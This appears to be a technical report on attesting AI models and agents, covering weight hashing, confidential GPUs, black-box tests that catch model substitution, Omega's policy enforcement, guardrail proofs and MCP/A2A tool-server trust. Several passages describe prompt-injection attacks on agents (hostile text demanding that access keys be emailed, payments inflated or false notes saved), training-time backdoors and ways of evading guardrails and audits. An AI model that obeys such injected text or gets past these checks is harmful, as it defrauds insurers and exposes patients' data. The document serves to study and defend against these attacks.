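- **Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that tunes a model for one task, such as reading hospital bills. A malicious adapter can change decisions without touching the main files.
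- **System prompt.** These are the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A single added sentence could tell it to trust a particular clinic.
- **Serving code.** This program feeds text to the model and picks each word of the reply from the probabilities the model computes.

Pinning the other components achieves little if nobody measures the serving code, because that code could load the approved weights but forward every prompt to a cheaper model.

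An agent's model, adapter and prompts often come from different organisations. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a compliance agent that combines an outside company's model with the enterprise's own adapter. The paper's system, Omega, treats all models, adapters and prompts as untrusted until it has measured them. One hash over everything would be simple to compare, but it would change whenever someone edited a prompt. Separate hashes are more practical because they show that the prompt has changed but the model hasn't.

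### Tying the hash to attestation

The insurer can connect the model's hash to the hardware's evidence in four ways. The simplest is to put the weights inside the measured image. In a Nitro Enclave, a changed weight then changes PCR0, so the insurer has only one value to check. This works for a small model, but with a large one, every fix to the control code means rebuilding the image and shipping the weights again. An enclave also has to hold its files in memory. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an enclave can need several times as much memory as its image takes up, so the paper's prototype had to receive the weights after startup.

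The second way leaves the weights on an ordinary disk and puts a short commitment to them in the measured startup settings. It uses dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks a read-only disk against a tree of hashes. Android phones have protected their system files like this since 2013, and AWS recommends it for the main file system of an attestable image. Tinfoil applies it to model weights with an open-source tool called Modelwrap. According to Tinfoil's blog post and Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, the process goes like this:

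1. Modelwrap downloads a model at a given Hugging Face commit and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs them into a read-only disk image with a fixed layout, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.
3. It computes a tree of hashes over the image, like the one in a transparency log, with a 32-byte root hash at the top.
4. Tinfoil writes the root hash into a configuration file and puts that file's hash on the kernel command line, the settings that the kernel receives at startup. The hardware's measurement covers this line.
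5. When the machine starts, its measured software checks the configuration file against the command line and attaches the weights through dm-verity.
6. Whenever the model server reads part of the weights, the kernel checks that part against the tree. If it doesn't match, the server gets a read error instead of the data.

The model server needs no changes. A user can check the root hash by running Modelwrap on the same commit. In general, recomputing a dm-verity root also requires the exact settings. The Linux kernel's *dm-verity* documentation lists the block size, the hash algorithm and a salt, which is an extra value mixed into every hash. Changing any of these gives a different root for the same weights.

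This method works only if the whole command line is the approved one. In the PCR12 flaw from the advisory that Miggo reproduces, an added startup setting could turn off the file system's integrity check, making a root hash in the settings useless.

In the third method, software hashes the model as it loads and extends a register with the result. AWS presenters did this in the talk that Kazuya transcribed. Their program extended PCR15 with the SHA-384 hash of the weights on an attested instance, and one of PCR16 to PCR22 in an enclave. AWS has published the code for the instance version. The insurer can compute the expected value in advance, but that value depends on the sequence of loads, so loading the same model twice extends the register twice and gives a different result.

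A register only records what the software loaded. It doesn't stop the machine from running an unapproved model, so someone has to check the evidence and refuse to deal with a machine that is running one. The insurer can do this by having its key server withhold the payment credential until the register contains the right value. The insurer also has to check the measurement of the program that did the hashing, since a malicious program could hash one file and load another.

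The fourth method, used in the Mistral demonstration that Kazuya transcribed, is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved code. This keeps the weights secret but gives the user weaker evidence of which model is running, because the owner could later encrypt a different model with the same key and the approved code would decrypt it too. AWS's sample application therefore also records the decrypted model's hash in PCR15. Tinfoil similarly combines disk encryption with a root hash for customers who want to keep their weights secret from Tinfoil.

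The claims agent's main model is large and rarely changes, so dm-verity is the best choice for it. A register suits a small adapter that the insurer retrains every week, because software can hash the adapter in protected memory in a fraction of a second.

### Checking 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. If one processor core can compute a SHA-256 hash at 2 gigabytes per second, a single hash of the whole model takes 70 seconds. Extra cores don't help, because each step of SHA-256 depends on the previous one. Hashing the shards separately, as the OpenSSF format does, lets several cores share the work until disk speed becomes the limit.

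A bigger problem is that if the model server rereads the file from disk after those 70 seconds, the host can replace it between the check and the reread. The software can avoid this by hashing the copy it loads, but then it can't detect a bad byte until it finishes hashing.

dm-verity instead divides the 140 gigabytes into blocks of 4 kilobytes, or 4,096 bytes. This makes about 34.2 million blocks, each with a 32-byte hash, for a total of 1.1 gigabytes of hashes. Since 128 hashes fit into one block, the next steps are short:

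| Level of the tree | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes of the data | 267,029 |
| Hashes of those blocks | 2,087 |
| Next level | 17 |
| Top block, whose hash is the root | 1 |

To check one block of weights, the kernel hashes it and follows at most four hash blocks up to the root of the hash tree. The tree adds 0.8% to the model's size, which matches Tinfoil's measurements. If the host changes a single bit, the kernel rejects the affected block when the server tries to read it, even long after startup. *fs-verity*, the Linux kernel documentation for a related tool that covers individual files, likewise explains that data is checked on every read because malicious disk firmware could otherwise alter a file after the initial hash.

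Tinfoil found that loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with verification. If the disk delivers 5 gigabytes per second, loading 140 gigabytes would take 50 seconds instead of 28. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. Building the image takes longer (just over four minutes for a 183-gigabyte model), but the insurer does it once per version. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed or protects the weights, so the confidential GPU has to protect them.

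To run this model on one of Google's H100 machines, the insurer would need an 8-bit version. That version has a different hash, so the publisher's signature on the original doesn't cover it. If the publisher hasn't released its own 8-bit version, the insurer needs evidence of where the new file came from. The insurer can publish the exact conversion procedure for others to repeat, if the procedure always gives the same output, or it can convert the model inside a TEE that signs the hashes of both files.

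### When the weights are secret

Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and recompute the hash, but outsiders can't do this for a closed model because they don't have its files. An attested hash can still show that the same model is running on Friday as on Monday. If the hash changes, though, a user can't tell whether the provider fixed a small fault or substituted a model half the size.

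Attesting the agent doesn't show which model is running if the model runs elsewhere. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an agent and its guardrail (software that screens replies and actions) inside a Nitro Enclave, but the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. The measured code determines which address the agent contacts and how it checks the server's certificate, so a user can verify that the request went to the real service but must still trust the provider about which model produced the reply.

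The hash of a secret model becomes more informative if it links to an audit. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol for a provider that won't reveal its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its test questions, since a provider who saw the questions could train the model to pass. It has three steps:

1. The provider may first convert the model to a smaller version. A TEE receives the encrypted original, quantises it and signs a statement that links the two hashes.
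2. The provider sends the encrypted model to a new TEE, and the auditor sends its encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It produces one overall score, signs it together with the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the result in a transparency log.
3. When a user connects, another TEE loads the model and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. With each reply, it signs a statement that ties together the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

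If the audited model later gives a harmful answer, the user can take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits, on the CPU cores of a Nitro Enclave. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
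|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version on confidential GPUs might cost as little as five times the ordinary price.

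Later work suggests that attestation could add even less overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 to attest to fine-tuning, quantisation, evaluation and individual replies. For an evaluation, the signed evidence includes hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score. The reported overhead for common operations is less than 11%, compared with the same machine without the system's measurements. Overhead is higher for datasets that don't fit in protected memory, because the system has to hash each record as it reads it. For example, computing statistics over a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

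The limits of what an attested audit proves are a bigger problem than its cost. The user learns that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on a secret test, but has to trust the auditor that the test was good. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that a provider could audit the quantised model as a valid approximation of the full one, then deploy the full one. The signed link shows that one file came from the other, but doesn't show that they behave alike, and the prototype's accuracy figures for the two differ by 7.5 percentage points. A careful user should insist on an audit of the exact version that answers their queries.

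The protocol also depends on the TEE's maker, which for the prototype is AWS. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let each user choose which evidence to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it also gives a thief more chances, because breaking any one TEE would be enough to leak the weights.

### Testing a model from the outside

An insurer that uses an ordinary API gets no attestation at all. It can only send prompts and study the replies, which researchers call black-box testing. Cai and colleagues tried the main methods and found quantisation especially hard to detect:

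- They trained classifiers to recognise a model by its writing. These reach about 98% accuracy on different models, but for a model and its quantised version they scored between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than a coin toss.
- They asked models to identify themselves. The models usually knew their family name but not their size or precision, and a hidden instruction could make Google's Gemma introduce itself as Meta's Llama.
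- They compared benchmark scores. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.
- They compared the log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word. This gave the clearest signal, but the values also varied with the GPU and the serving software, and many providers don't return them.

Model equality testing (MET) collects many replies from the API and many from a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. In the same study, MET detected quantisation less than 20% of the time on smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but when the provider sent only one request in five to a quantised model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the test's false-alarm rate.

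A provider can also cheat selectively by sending well-known benchmark questions it recognises to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Newer tests are designed to work with ordinary-looking prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each API reply among replies from a genuine copy of the model. If the API is running the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The paper evaluates the test on quantised, fine-tuned, jailbroken and fully replaced models. The auditor needs to run the genuine model locally, so the test can't be used for closed models.

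*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. These facts are harder than the height of Everest, which every good model gets right, but easier than the height of an unnamed hill, which none reliably gets right. The auditor uses the official API to collect a few hundred questions for which one model gives the same number every time, often a wrong one, while other models give different numbers. The auditor then asks the suspect API the same questions and counts the mismatches.

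The auditor had 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the genuine model contradicted its own earlier answers on 1.3% of them, or about 3. Its true mismatch rate could be higher, so the test assumes the highest rate still plausible at 99% confidence, about 4.4%. It then flags an API if that rate would produce at least as many mismatches less than 5% of the time. By this calculation, the limit is about 16 mismatches, or 7%. One reseller failed with 13.4%, and another passed with 5.4%.

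Across 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions where the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models, or in 28 checks in a later round on newer models. Zero in 44 is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6%. Fang and colleagues also compared KBF with five other tests, and varied the system prompt, the temperature (the randomness setting) and the added documents to see whether honest services would still pass.

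| Test | What it examines | False alarms, same settings | False alarms, changed settings | Substitutions caught, changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | Obscure facts | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| MET | Overall distribution of replies | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap | Replies to fixed prompts | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | How replies shift when the prompt changes slightly | 1 of 16 | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
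| IRIS | Biases in supposedly random output | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| GateScope | Replies to fixed prompts | 0 of 12 | Not tested | Not tested |

MET's 29 false alarms don't necessarily mean the test is faulty, because it assumes identical settings and a new system prompt changes the distribution of replies. But a customer usually can't see a reseller's settings, so the test isn't much use for accusing a reseller of running a different model.

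Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of them for Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the limit for flagging. On seven platforms that sold Claude at two prices, mismatches averaged about 16% on the cheap tier and 5% to 8% on the expensive one. This pattern fits resellers substituting a different model, but Fang and colleagues do not claim that they did, because a flag shows only that the replies are inconsistent with the official model.

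Auditing GPT-6 Astra with KBF costs about $0.67 once the questions exist. KBF's main results cover swaps between different models, so they give little evidence that it can detect the quantised copies that defeated the methods Cai and colleagues tried. It's also weaker when a reseller swaps the model for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it caught the swap 95% of the time only once 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class. A reseller that recognises the questions can still evade it. And because the auditor collects the correct answers from the official API, KBF can't catch an official provider that was already serving the wrong model at that point.

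A test like this is probably the best option for customers of a closed-model reseller, and it's worth repeating every month. A provider of open-weight models has less excuse for not offering a better check. Cai and colleagues found that serving an 8-billion-parameter model from a TEE with a confidential GPU reduced throughput by 15% with a single request, but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

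### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash doesn't rule out poisoning during training. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, explains that inspecting the weights doesn't reveal malicious behaviour, which appears only when the model runs. If the model misbehaved only on claims with a certain invoice number, an audit would also miss the back door unless the auditor happened to try that number.

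Pinning a safety filter along with the model has similar limits. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, even though the attestation correctly showed that it had run. Users need the guardrail's source code to verify it, so a malicious developer can study that code too and look for inputs that get past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

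The same hash also doesn't guarantee the same output. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of two open-weight models, with random sampling turned off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in how GPUs and serving programs do the arithmetic. So if a claimant disputes a refusal, the insurer may not be able to reproduce it by rerunning the pinned model.

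Checking which model made a decision requires a record from the time of that decision. The designs by Schnabl and colleagues and by Chantasantitam and colleagues create this record by signing the hashes of the model, the prompt and the reply together. A signature on the model files alone isn't enough because it covers the stored model and not its outputs, as Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft on attesting AI models. In the enclave that Jin and colleagues used, producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5, so a claims agent could produce one for every decision.

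## What does it take to protect a whole agent, with its tools and memory?

A pinned model on a confidential GPU protects the claims agent while the model reads a medical file and writes its reply. This arrangement is called confidential inference, and it covers only one step of the agent's work. For the claims agent, it leaves five gaps:

- The control code may run on an ordinary machine, where the host can change a payment order after the model has written it.
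- The payment credential is in the control code's memory, not on the GPU.
- The agent's notes about earlier claims go to a disk that the host controls.
- The host can restart the agent from last week's disk, so that it forgets this week's payments.
- Messages go to tools and other agents that the insurer has never checked.

Running the control code in a confidential virtual machine closes the first two gaps against the host, but the remaining gaps need other mechanisms, on which there is little research. Forough and colleagues compared seven systems and found two that directly protect tool calls and only one that directly protects the confidentiality of an agent's memory.

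### Many agents in one confidential virtual machine

Omega, which Bodea and colleagues presented in December 2025, is one of the most complete attempts so far to protect a whole agent. The obvious design, a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent, scales poorly. These machines took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per host. In a simulation of this design with 10,000 agents, based on 12 hours of Azure traffic, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds to be scheduled.

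Omega instead puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and separates them with SEV-SNP's privilege levels. The reverse map table records the owner of each memory page and what each privilege level may do with that page.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Records measurements of the software that starts after it and sets the other levels' memory permissions |
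| 1 | Platform and orchestrator | Control the disk, network and GPU, start agents and check their actions |
| 2 | Agents and model server | Run in separate sandboxes with no direct access to the disk or network |

An attacker who takes over the claims agent at level 2 can't read or change the software that checks its payments at level 1. To use a tool, the agent has to send the orchestrator a request using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. Omega uses Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, for messages between agents. Agents in the same virtual machine exchange these messages through shared memory, which was three to seven times faster than the usual web connection.

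The agents also share a model server, which runs the model on a confidential GPU and prevents the agents from accessing the weights. Sharing saves a lot of GPU memory, but a bug in the server could expose one agent's prompts to another.

### Memory that the host can't roll back

A Nitro Enclave's parent or Omega's host can return an old copy of the encrypted list of paid claims. To detect this, Omega keeps an agent's long-term memory in an encrypted, append-only log. Each entry gets a number from a trusted counter that only goes up and can't be reset by the host.

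Suppose the claims agent records a payment as entry 1,041, and the host then restores yesterday's disk, which ends at entry 1,020. Every old entry decrypts correctly, but the counter stands at 1,041, so Omega can detect that 21 entries are missing. It can't recover them, so the agent should stop paying claims until someone compares its records with the payment system's.

The counter has to survive a restart, so it can't be kept only in the virtual machine's memory. ROTE, one of the earlier designs that Bodea and colleagues cite, keeps the counter on several machines, so an attacker would have to reset all of them. An insurer that wants to build something like Omega has to choose such a counter and trust whoever runs it. Forough and colleagues say Omega protects only partially against stale data.

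### Attesting only what has changed

An ordinary attestation report for a confidential virtual machine doesn't show which agent, model or adapter handled a particular claim. Measuring everything again for each claim would be slow, so Omega uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation:

1. The insurer sends a nonce to Omega.
2. Omega creates a key pair and requests a report from AMD's security processor. The report includes the nonce, a hash of the public key and a hash of the GPU's own attestation report.
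3. The insurer checks the evidence, including the measurements of Omega's software, and the two sides agree on an encryption key. They do this only once.
4. The insurer submits a claim with a new nonce and a policy, which is a list of rules for what the agent may do.
5. On first use, Omega fetches the agent's code, the model, any adapters and the agent developer's policy from a registry. It hashes them and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
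6. When the agent has finished, Omega hashes the input, the insurer's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes in a new report and returns it with the result.

The insurer can then link a payment decision to the model, adapter, code and rules that produced it.

| What Omega attests | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds | Once |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | When first used |
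| Agent | 1.6 seconds | When first used |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | For every request |

Repeating all four for 100 claims would take about 43 minutes. If Omega reuses the first three, the total falls to about 46 seconds.

Bodea and colleagues used the Tamarin Prover, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof holds for any number of agents, even if an attacker can read, change or drop every network message. It assumes that the CPU's and GPU's attestation works and that the connection to the registry is secure. The DDRop attack has since broken the first assumption on Intel TDX, though Omega runs on AMD. The proof is about a model of the protocol, so it doesn't rule out bugs in Omega's code.

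### What the prototype tested

The prototype ran on a server with AMD processors and one NVIDIA H100. For the speed tests, its agents used an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They carried out tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of chores on realistic websites, such as tracking an order in an online shop. Bodea and colleagues left out two of the six sites because of technical problems. They compared Omega with designs that give each agent its own container or virtual machine.

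| Each agent's own environment | Omega's time per turn | Omega's memory use | Time to start an agent, against about 0.1 seconds for Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | 5% to 20% lower | 10.55 times lower | About 18 seconds |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 7% higher on average | 5.66 times lower | About 6.5 seconds |
| Container | 36% higher on average | 1.54 GiB higher | About 0.03 seconds |

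A turn consists of the model's reply and the agent's action on it. The GPU's confidential mode causes much of the slowdown compared with containers. The first word of a reply took 31 milliseconds in Omega, 23 in an ordinary virtual machine and 20 in a container. These are good results for a system that protects both CPU and GPU, but the times per turn exclude the time spent calculating measurements. The model was also small, so it is hard to predict from these tests how a much larger one would perform.

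A more serious limitation is that the prototype ran without the privilege levels or the trusted boot, the chain of measurements from the monitor up to the orchestrator. The tests therefore provide no evidence that the barrier between a hostile agent and the software that supervises it would hold. Bodea and colleagues separately estimated how much the privilege levels would slow the system. A switch between levels takes about 0.01 milliseconds, and they calculated that all the switches together would add no more than 0.03% to a task's running time, which is plausible.

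### Rules that the agent can't change

Omega's orchestrator checks every MCP and A2A message against the policy before sending it on. The agent can't skip the check or edit the rules, whatever its model has read. In Omega's policy language, the insurer's rule for payments might look like this:

```
pay :- endpointIs("payment-system")
     ∧ functionIs("pay_claim")
     ∧ isInList(argVal("payee"), approved_clinics)
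     ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 5000)
     ∧ le(numCalls("pay_claim"), 1)
```

The agent may make one payment of up to $5,000 to a clinic on the approved list. The orchestrator refuses anything the rules don't allow. A check took about 40 milliseconds, while the model's reply took 1.67 seconds.

Bodea and colleagues tested such rules with attacks they based on the benchmark *MCPSecBench* (2025). For this test they used a larger model, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, and mock tools that reported whether the agent had misused them. They tried 20 user prompts for each type of attack and repeated the test ten times.

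| Attack | Example of what the hostile text demanded | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email the user's access keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated call | Buy two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resource | Open a file that the agent was told to leave alone | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Display stored credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
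| Changed plan | Add $1,000 to a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because Bodea and colleagues wrote each policy for the attack it had to stop. For example, a rule that permits one purchase will always block the second. It is harder to write rules that stop attacks nobody has thought of, and the test doesn't measure that.

Without hostile text, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts. Hostile text reduced this to 71.2%, and the policy raised it only to 81%. For a small DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 76% to 18.3% and recovered to 27.3%. So an attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to stop claims from going through.

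The test also left out attacks in which a malicious server impersonates a trusted tool or describes a tool misleadingly, because Omega's design is supposed to prevent them through attestation. Forough and colleagues write that Omega's evaluation showed how easily attackers can impersonate tool servers without attestation, but the test didn't include impersonation.

### Why prompt injection survives attestation

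Omega's attestation doesn't protect the agent from a forged hospital letter containing instructions to approve a claim. The approved code passes the letter to the approved model, so the hardware's measurements don't change. If the letter was part of the request, Omega's report would correctly show that the approved agent received it and decided to pay.

In ordinary software, the program decides what to do with a document. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's model chooses the next action based on everything in its context, so a sentence in a document can redirect the agent without breaking any authentication. A hospital's digital signature would expose a forged document, but it wouldn't help if the hospital's own system forwarded a form in which the claimant had typed the instruction.

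A policy limits what the agent can do after it reads the letter. The insurer might let the agent open only the current claim's files, write only to approved recipients, and make payments under the rule above.

| What the letter makes the claims agent do | Does the policy stop it? |
|---|---|
| Send the medical file to a stranger | Yes, the recipient isn't on the list |
| Open other claimants' files | Yes, they don't belong to this claim |
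| Pay an unknown account | Yes, the payee isn't on the list |
| Pay the same bill twice | Yes, within one request |
| Pay $4,800 for a $1,200 bill | No, the amount is below the limit |
| Approve an invalid claim from an approved clinic | No, the payment looks like any other |
| Include a diagnosis in a message to the wrong approved recipient | No, unless a rule also checks the content |
| Save a note that a certain clinic needs no further checks | No, the rules cover messages to tools and agents, not notes |
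| Reject a valid claim | No, the agent makes no forbidden call |

The insurer can close some of these gaps with better rules. If the hospital sends a signed electronic bill, ordinary code can check the payment against it and reject the $4,800. The policy can also require a claims handler to confirm large payments. Omega's result for changed transfers depends on this kind of confirmation, which works only if the person notices that the amount is wrong.

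The false note is a worse problem, because the log's rollback protection preserves it along with the true records, and the agent may rely on it for months. The insurer should let the agent save facts about a claim but keep the list of trusted clinics where the agent can't change it. Omega also logs the agent's actions and the policy decisions, so an investigator can at least find out when the agent saved the note and which other claims it handled afterwards.

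The insurer can't use any attestation scheme to determine whether a claim is valid. That requires judging the medical evidence, which the insurer uses a model to do because simple rules aren't enough.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Unlike Omega's rules, which restrict actions, a guardrail such as Llama Guard checks text. Someone who uses another company's agent may want evidence that its guardrail ran, since the developer could advertise one and skip it to save money. Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail, published in March 2026, to provide that evidence.

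The guardrail is part of an open-source wrapper program that handles all of the agent's input and output. An AWS Nitro Enclave measures the wrapper at startup, and the wrapper then loads the developer's agent, which can remain secret. With each reply, the enclave provides a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user computes the measurement from the published code and the hash from the conversation, then checks that both match the document.

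Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that they also offered as a Telegram chatbot. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the user's check caught every change. Generating a reply took 25% to 38% longer than without the enclave. The machine cost 18.5 times as much ($0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104) because the enclave has to hold its whole software system in memory. Running one agent all month therefore costs about $130 more, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

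A guardrail can be wrong even when there is proof that it ran. Llama Guard 3 missed some unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged as unsafe was safe. Users who see that many false alarms may ask the developer to turn the guardrail off.

The agent is another weak point. It runs inside the enclave, but the enclave's measurement doesn't cover it. If it can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompt text from the developer, not programs. This is safer, but it rules out agents that need their own code.

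In the experiments, the Llama Guard model also ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to model providers. As with the agent's own model, the user has to trust outside companies to say truthfully which model answered. The insurer could avoid this by running the guardrail on its own confidential GPU.

### Checking the tool server

The claims agent reaches its tools through MCP servers, programs that each offer one or more tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) distinguishes servers that run as local processes, inside the same trust boundary as the agent's application, from servers on the network. The insurer can put a local bill calculator in its own TEE and measure it, but it can't do this with a hospital's records server.

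*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the original MCP specification. A server declares its own capabilities, and nobody verifies them. A server can also send the agent's model a prompt, which the model can't distinguish from one written by the user. Finally, text from one server can influence what the agent does with another, so a malicious server that looks up clinic addresses could trigger a payment through another server.

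Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that gives each server a certificate listing its permitted capabilities. Each message carries an authentication code, a timestamp and a nonce, and the agent marks prompts that come from servers. The user has to agree before information passes from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with plain MCP and 12.4% with AttestMCP, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message before caching. These models are from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

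Maloyan and Namiot tested attacks that cross from one server to another and also measured how separating the servers affects ordinary work.

| Separation between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in plain MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user for approval by default, but the 8.7% success rate reported for these attacks is for the strict setting. The overall 12.4% may therefore be too optimistic for the default. Both figures for user approval also assume that people read the requests carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot concede that many will get used to clicking "Allow".

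AttestMCP's certificates come from platform vendors such as Anthropic or JetBrains, which check who controls a server's web domain or software account. It doesn't use hardware attestation, although Forough and colleagues list it as TEE-backed. A certificate can show that the records server belongs to the hospital, but not which code it runs. Indirect injection, in which a legitimate server returns a document containing hostile text, still succeeded 18.4% of the time.

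*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that tool servers publish an attestation document at a standard web address. The agent's host application would check the document before connecting, then allow only the tools on its own list for that server. It makes sense to separate verifying a server from deciding which tools to allow, because an insurer may trust a hospital's server to return scans but not to delete them. According to the paper, today's public MCP servers don't publish such documents, so for now the host must rely on a locally signed description.

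A tool server could also run in a TEE and send hardware evidence. The insurer would then know that the hospital's administrators couldn't secretly alter the program that returns the scans. Forough and colleagues report that there is no standard way to do this with MCP yet. They also warn that an attested tool can still return harmful instructions or false data.

### Agents from different organisations

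When the hospital has its own agent, the insurer's agent may hand it a whole task instead of calling a single tool. In A2A, an agent introduces itself with an agent card, a file that lists its identity, skills and address. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), each agent writes its own card, signing is optional, and every later step depends on the card. An impostor can publish a card and claim to represent the hospital.

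In *BlockA2A*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose recording agents' identities on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The hospital's agent would create a key pair and a document containing its public key, address and permissions, then register the document's hash on the ledger. When the claims agent receives a message from it, the claims agent looks up the hash, checks that nobody has revoked the identity and fetches the document. It then verifies that the document matches the hash, that the message's signature is valid and that the sender has permission for the request.

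The ledger also stores hashes of tasks and results, so neither side can later deny what it sent. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, enforce access rules and can withdraw a compromised agent's rights. Zou and colleagues report that most of the important security operations take less than a second.

BlockA2A helps to settle disputes, but its identity document contains no measurement of the agent's code. If an attacker takes over the hospital's agent and uses its key, the attacker's messages will pass every check until someone revokes the identity. The blockchain isn't essential, since BlockA2A's successor from the same group, *InterSAGE* (2026), uses ordinary cryptography instead. *AIP* (2026) argues that looking up identities on a blockchain causes delays, and that the claims agent still needs an outside reason to believe a registered identity belongs to the hospital.

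### Evidence across a chain of agents

Suppose the claims agent asks the hospital's agent for a scan, and the hospital's agent requests it from a laboratory's tool server. All three run in TEEs, and each agent checks the attestation evidence of the system it calls. The insurer therefore has evidence about the hospital's agent but none about the laboratory's server, even though the scan determines whether the insurer pays.

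The hospital's agent could forward the laboratory's evidence. The insurer would then need reference values for the laboratory's software and a verifier for its hardware, and it would have to keep both current for every laboratory that every hospital uses. The evidence should contain a nonce from the insurer, or the hospital's agent could send old evidence. The evidence also has to be tied to this scan, since genuine evidence from the laboratory doesn't prove that the scan came from there.

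The insurer could instead accept the hospital's word that it checked the laboratory. This is much simpler but justified only if the hospital's measured code really performs the check and its policy is as strict as the insurer's. Forough and colleagues consider this one of the more basic open problems. They found no complete method that combines code identity, origin, freshness, revocation and the limits of each agent's authority.

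Omega avoids much of the problem by running cooperating agents in one confidential virtual machine, where a single system measures them all. This suits an insurer with separate agents for reading bills and checking policies, but a hospital is unlikely to move its agent into the insurer's machine.

Even perfect evidence about all three programs wouldn't show that they kept to the original request. The insurer asked for one scan to settle one claim. Each agent restated the request in its own words, so by the time it reaches the laboratory, it may have become a request for the patient's entire history. In *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, Trujillo (2026) proposes signed records of which agent started which. These would help an investigator trace the request, but they don't by themselves limit what the next agent asks for.

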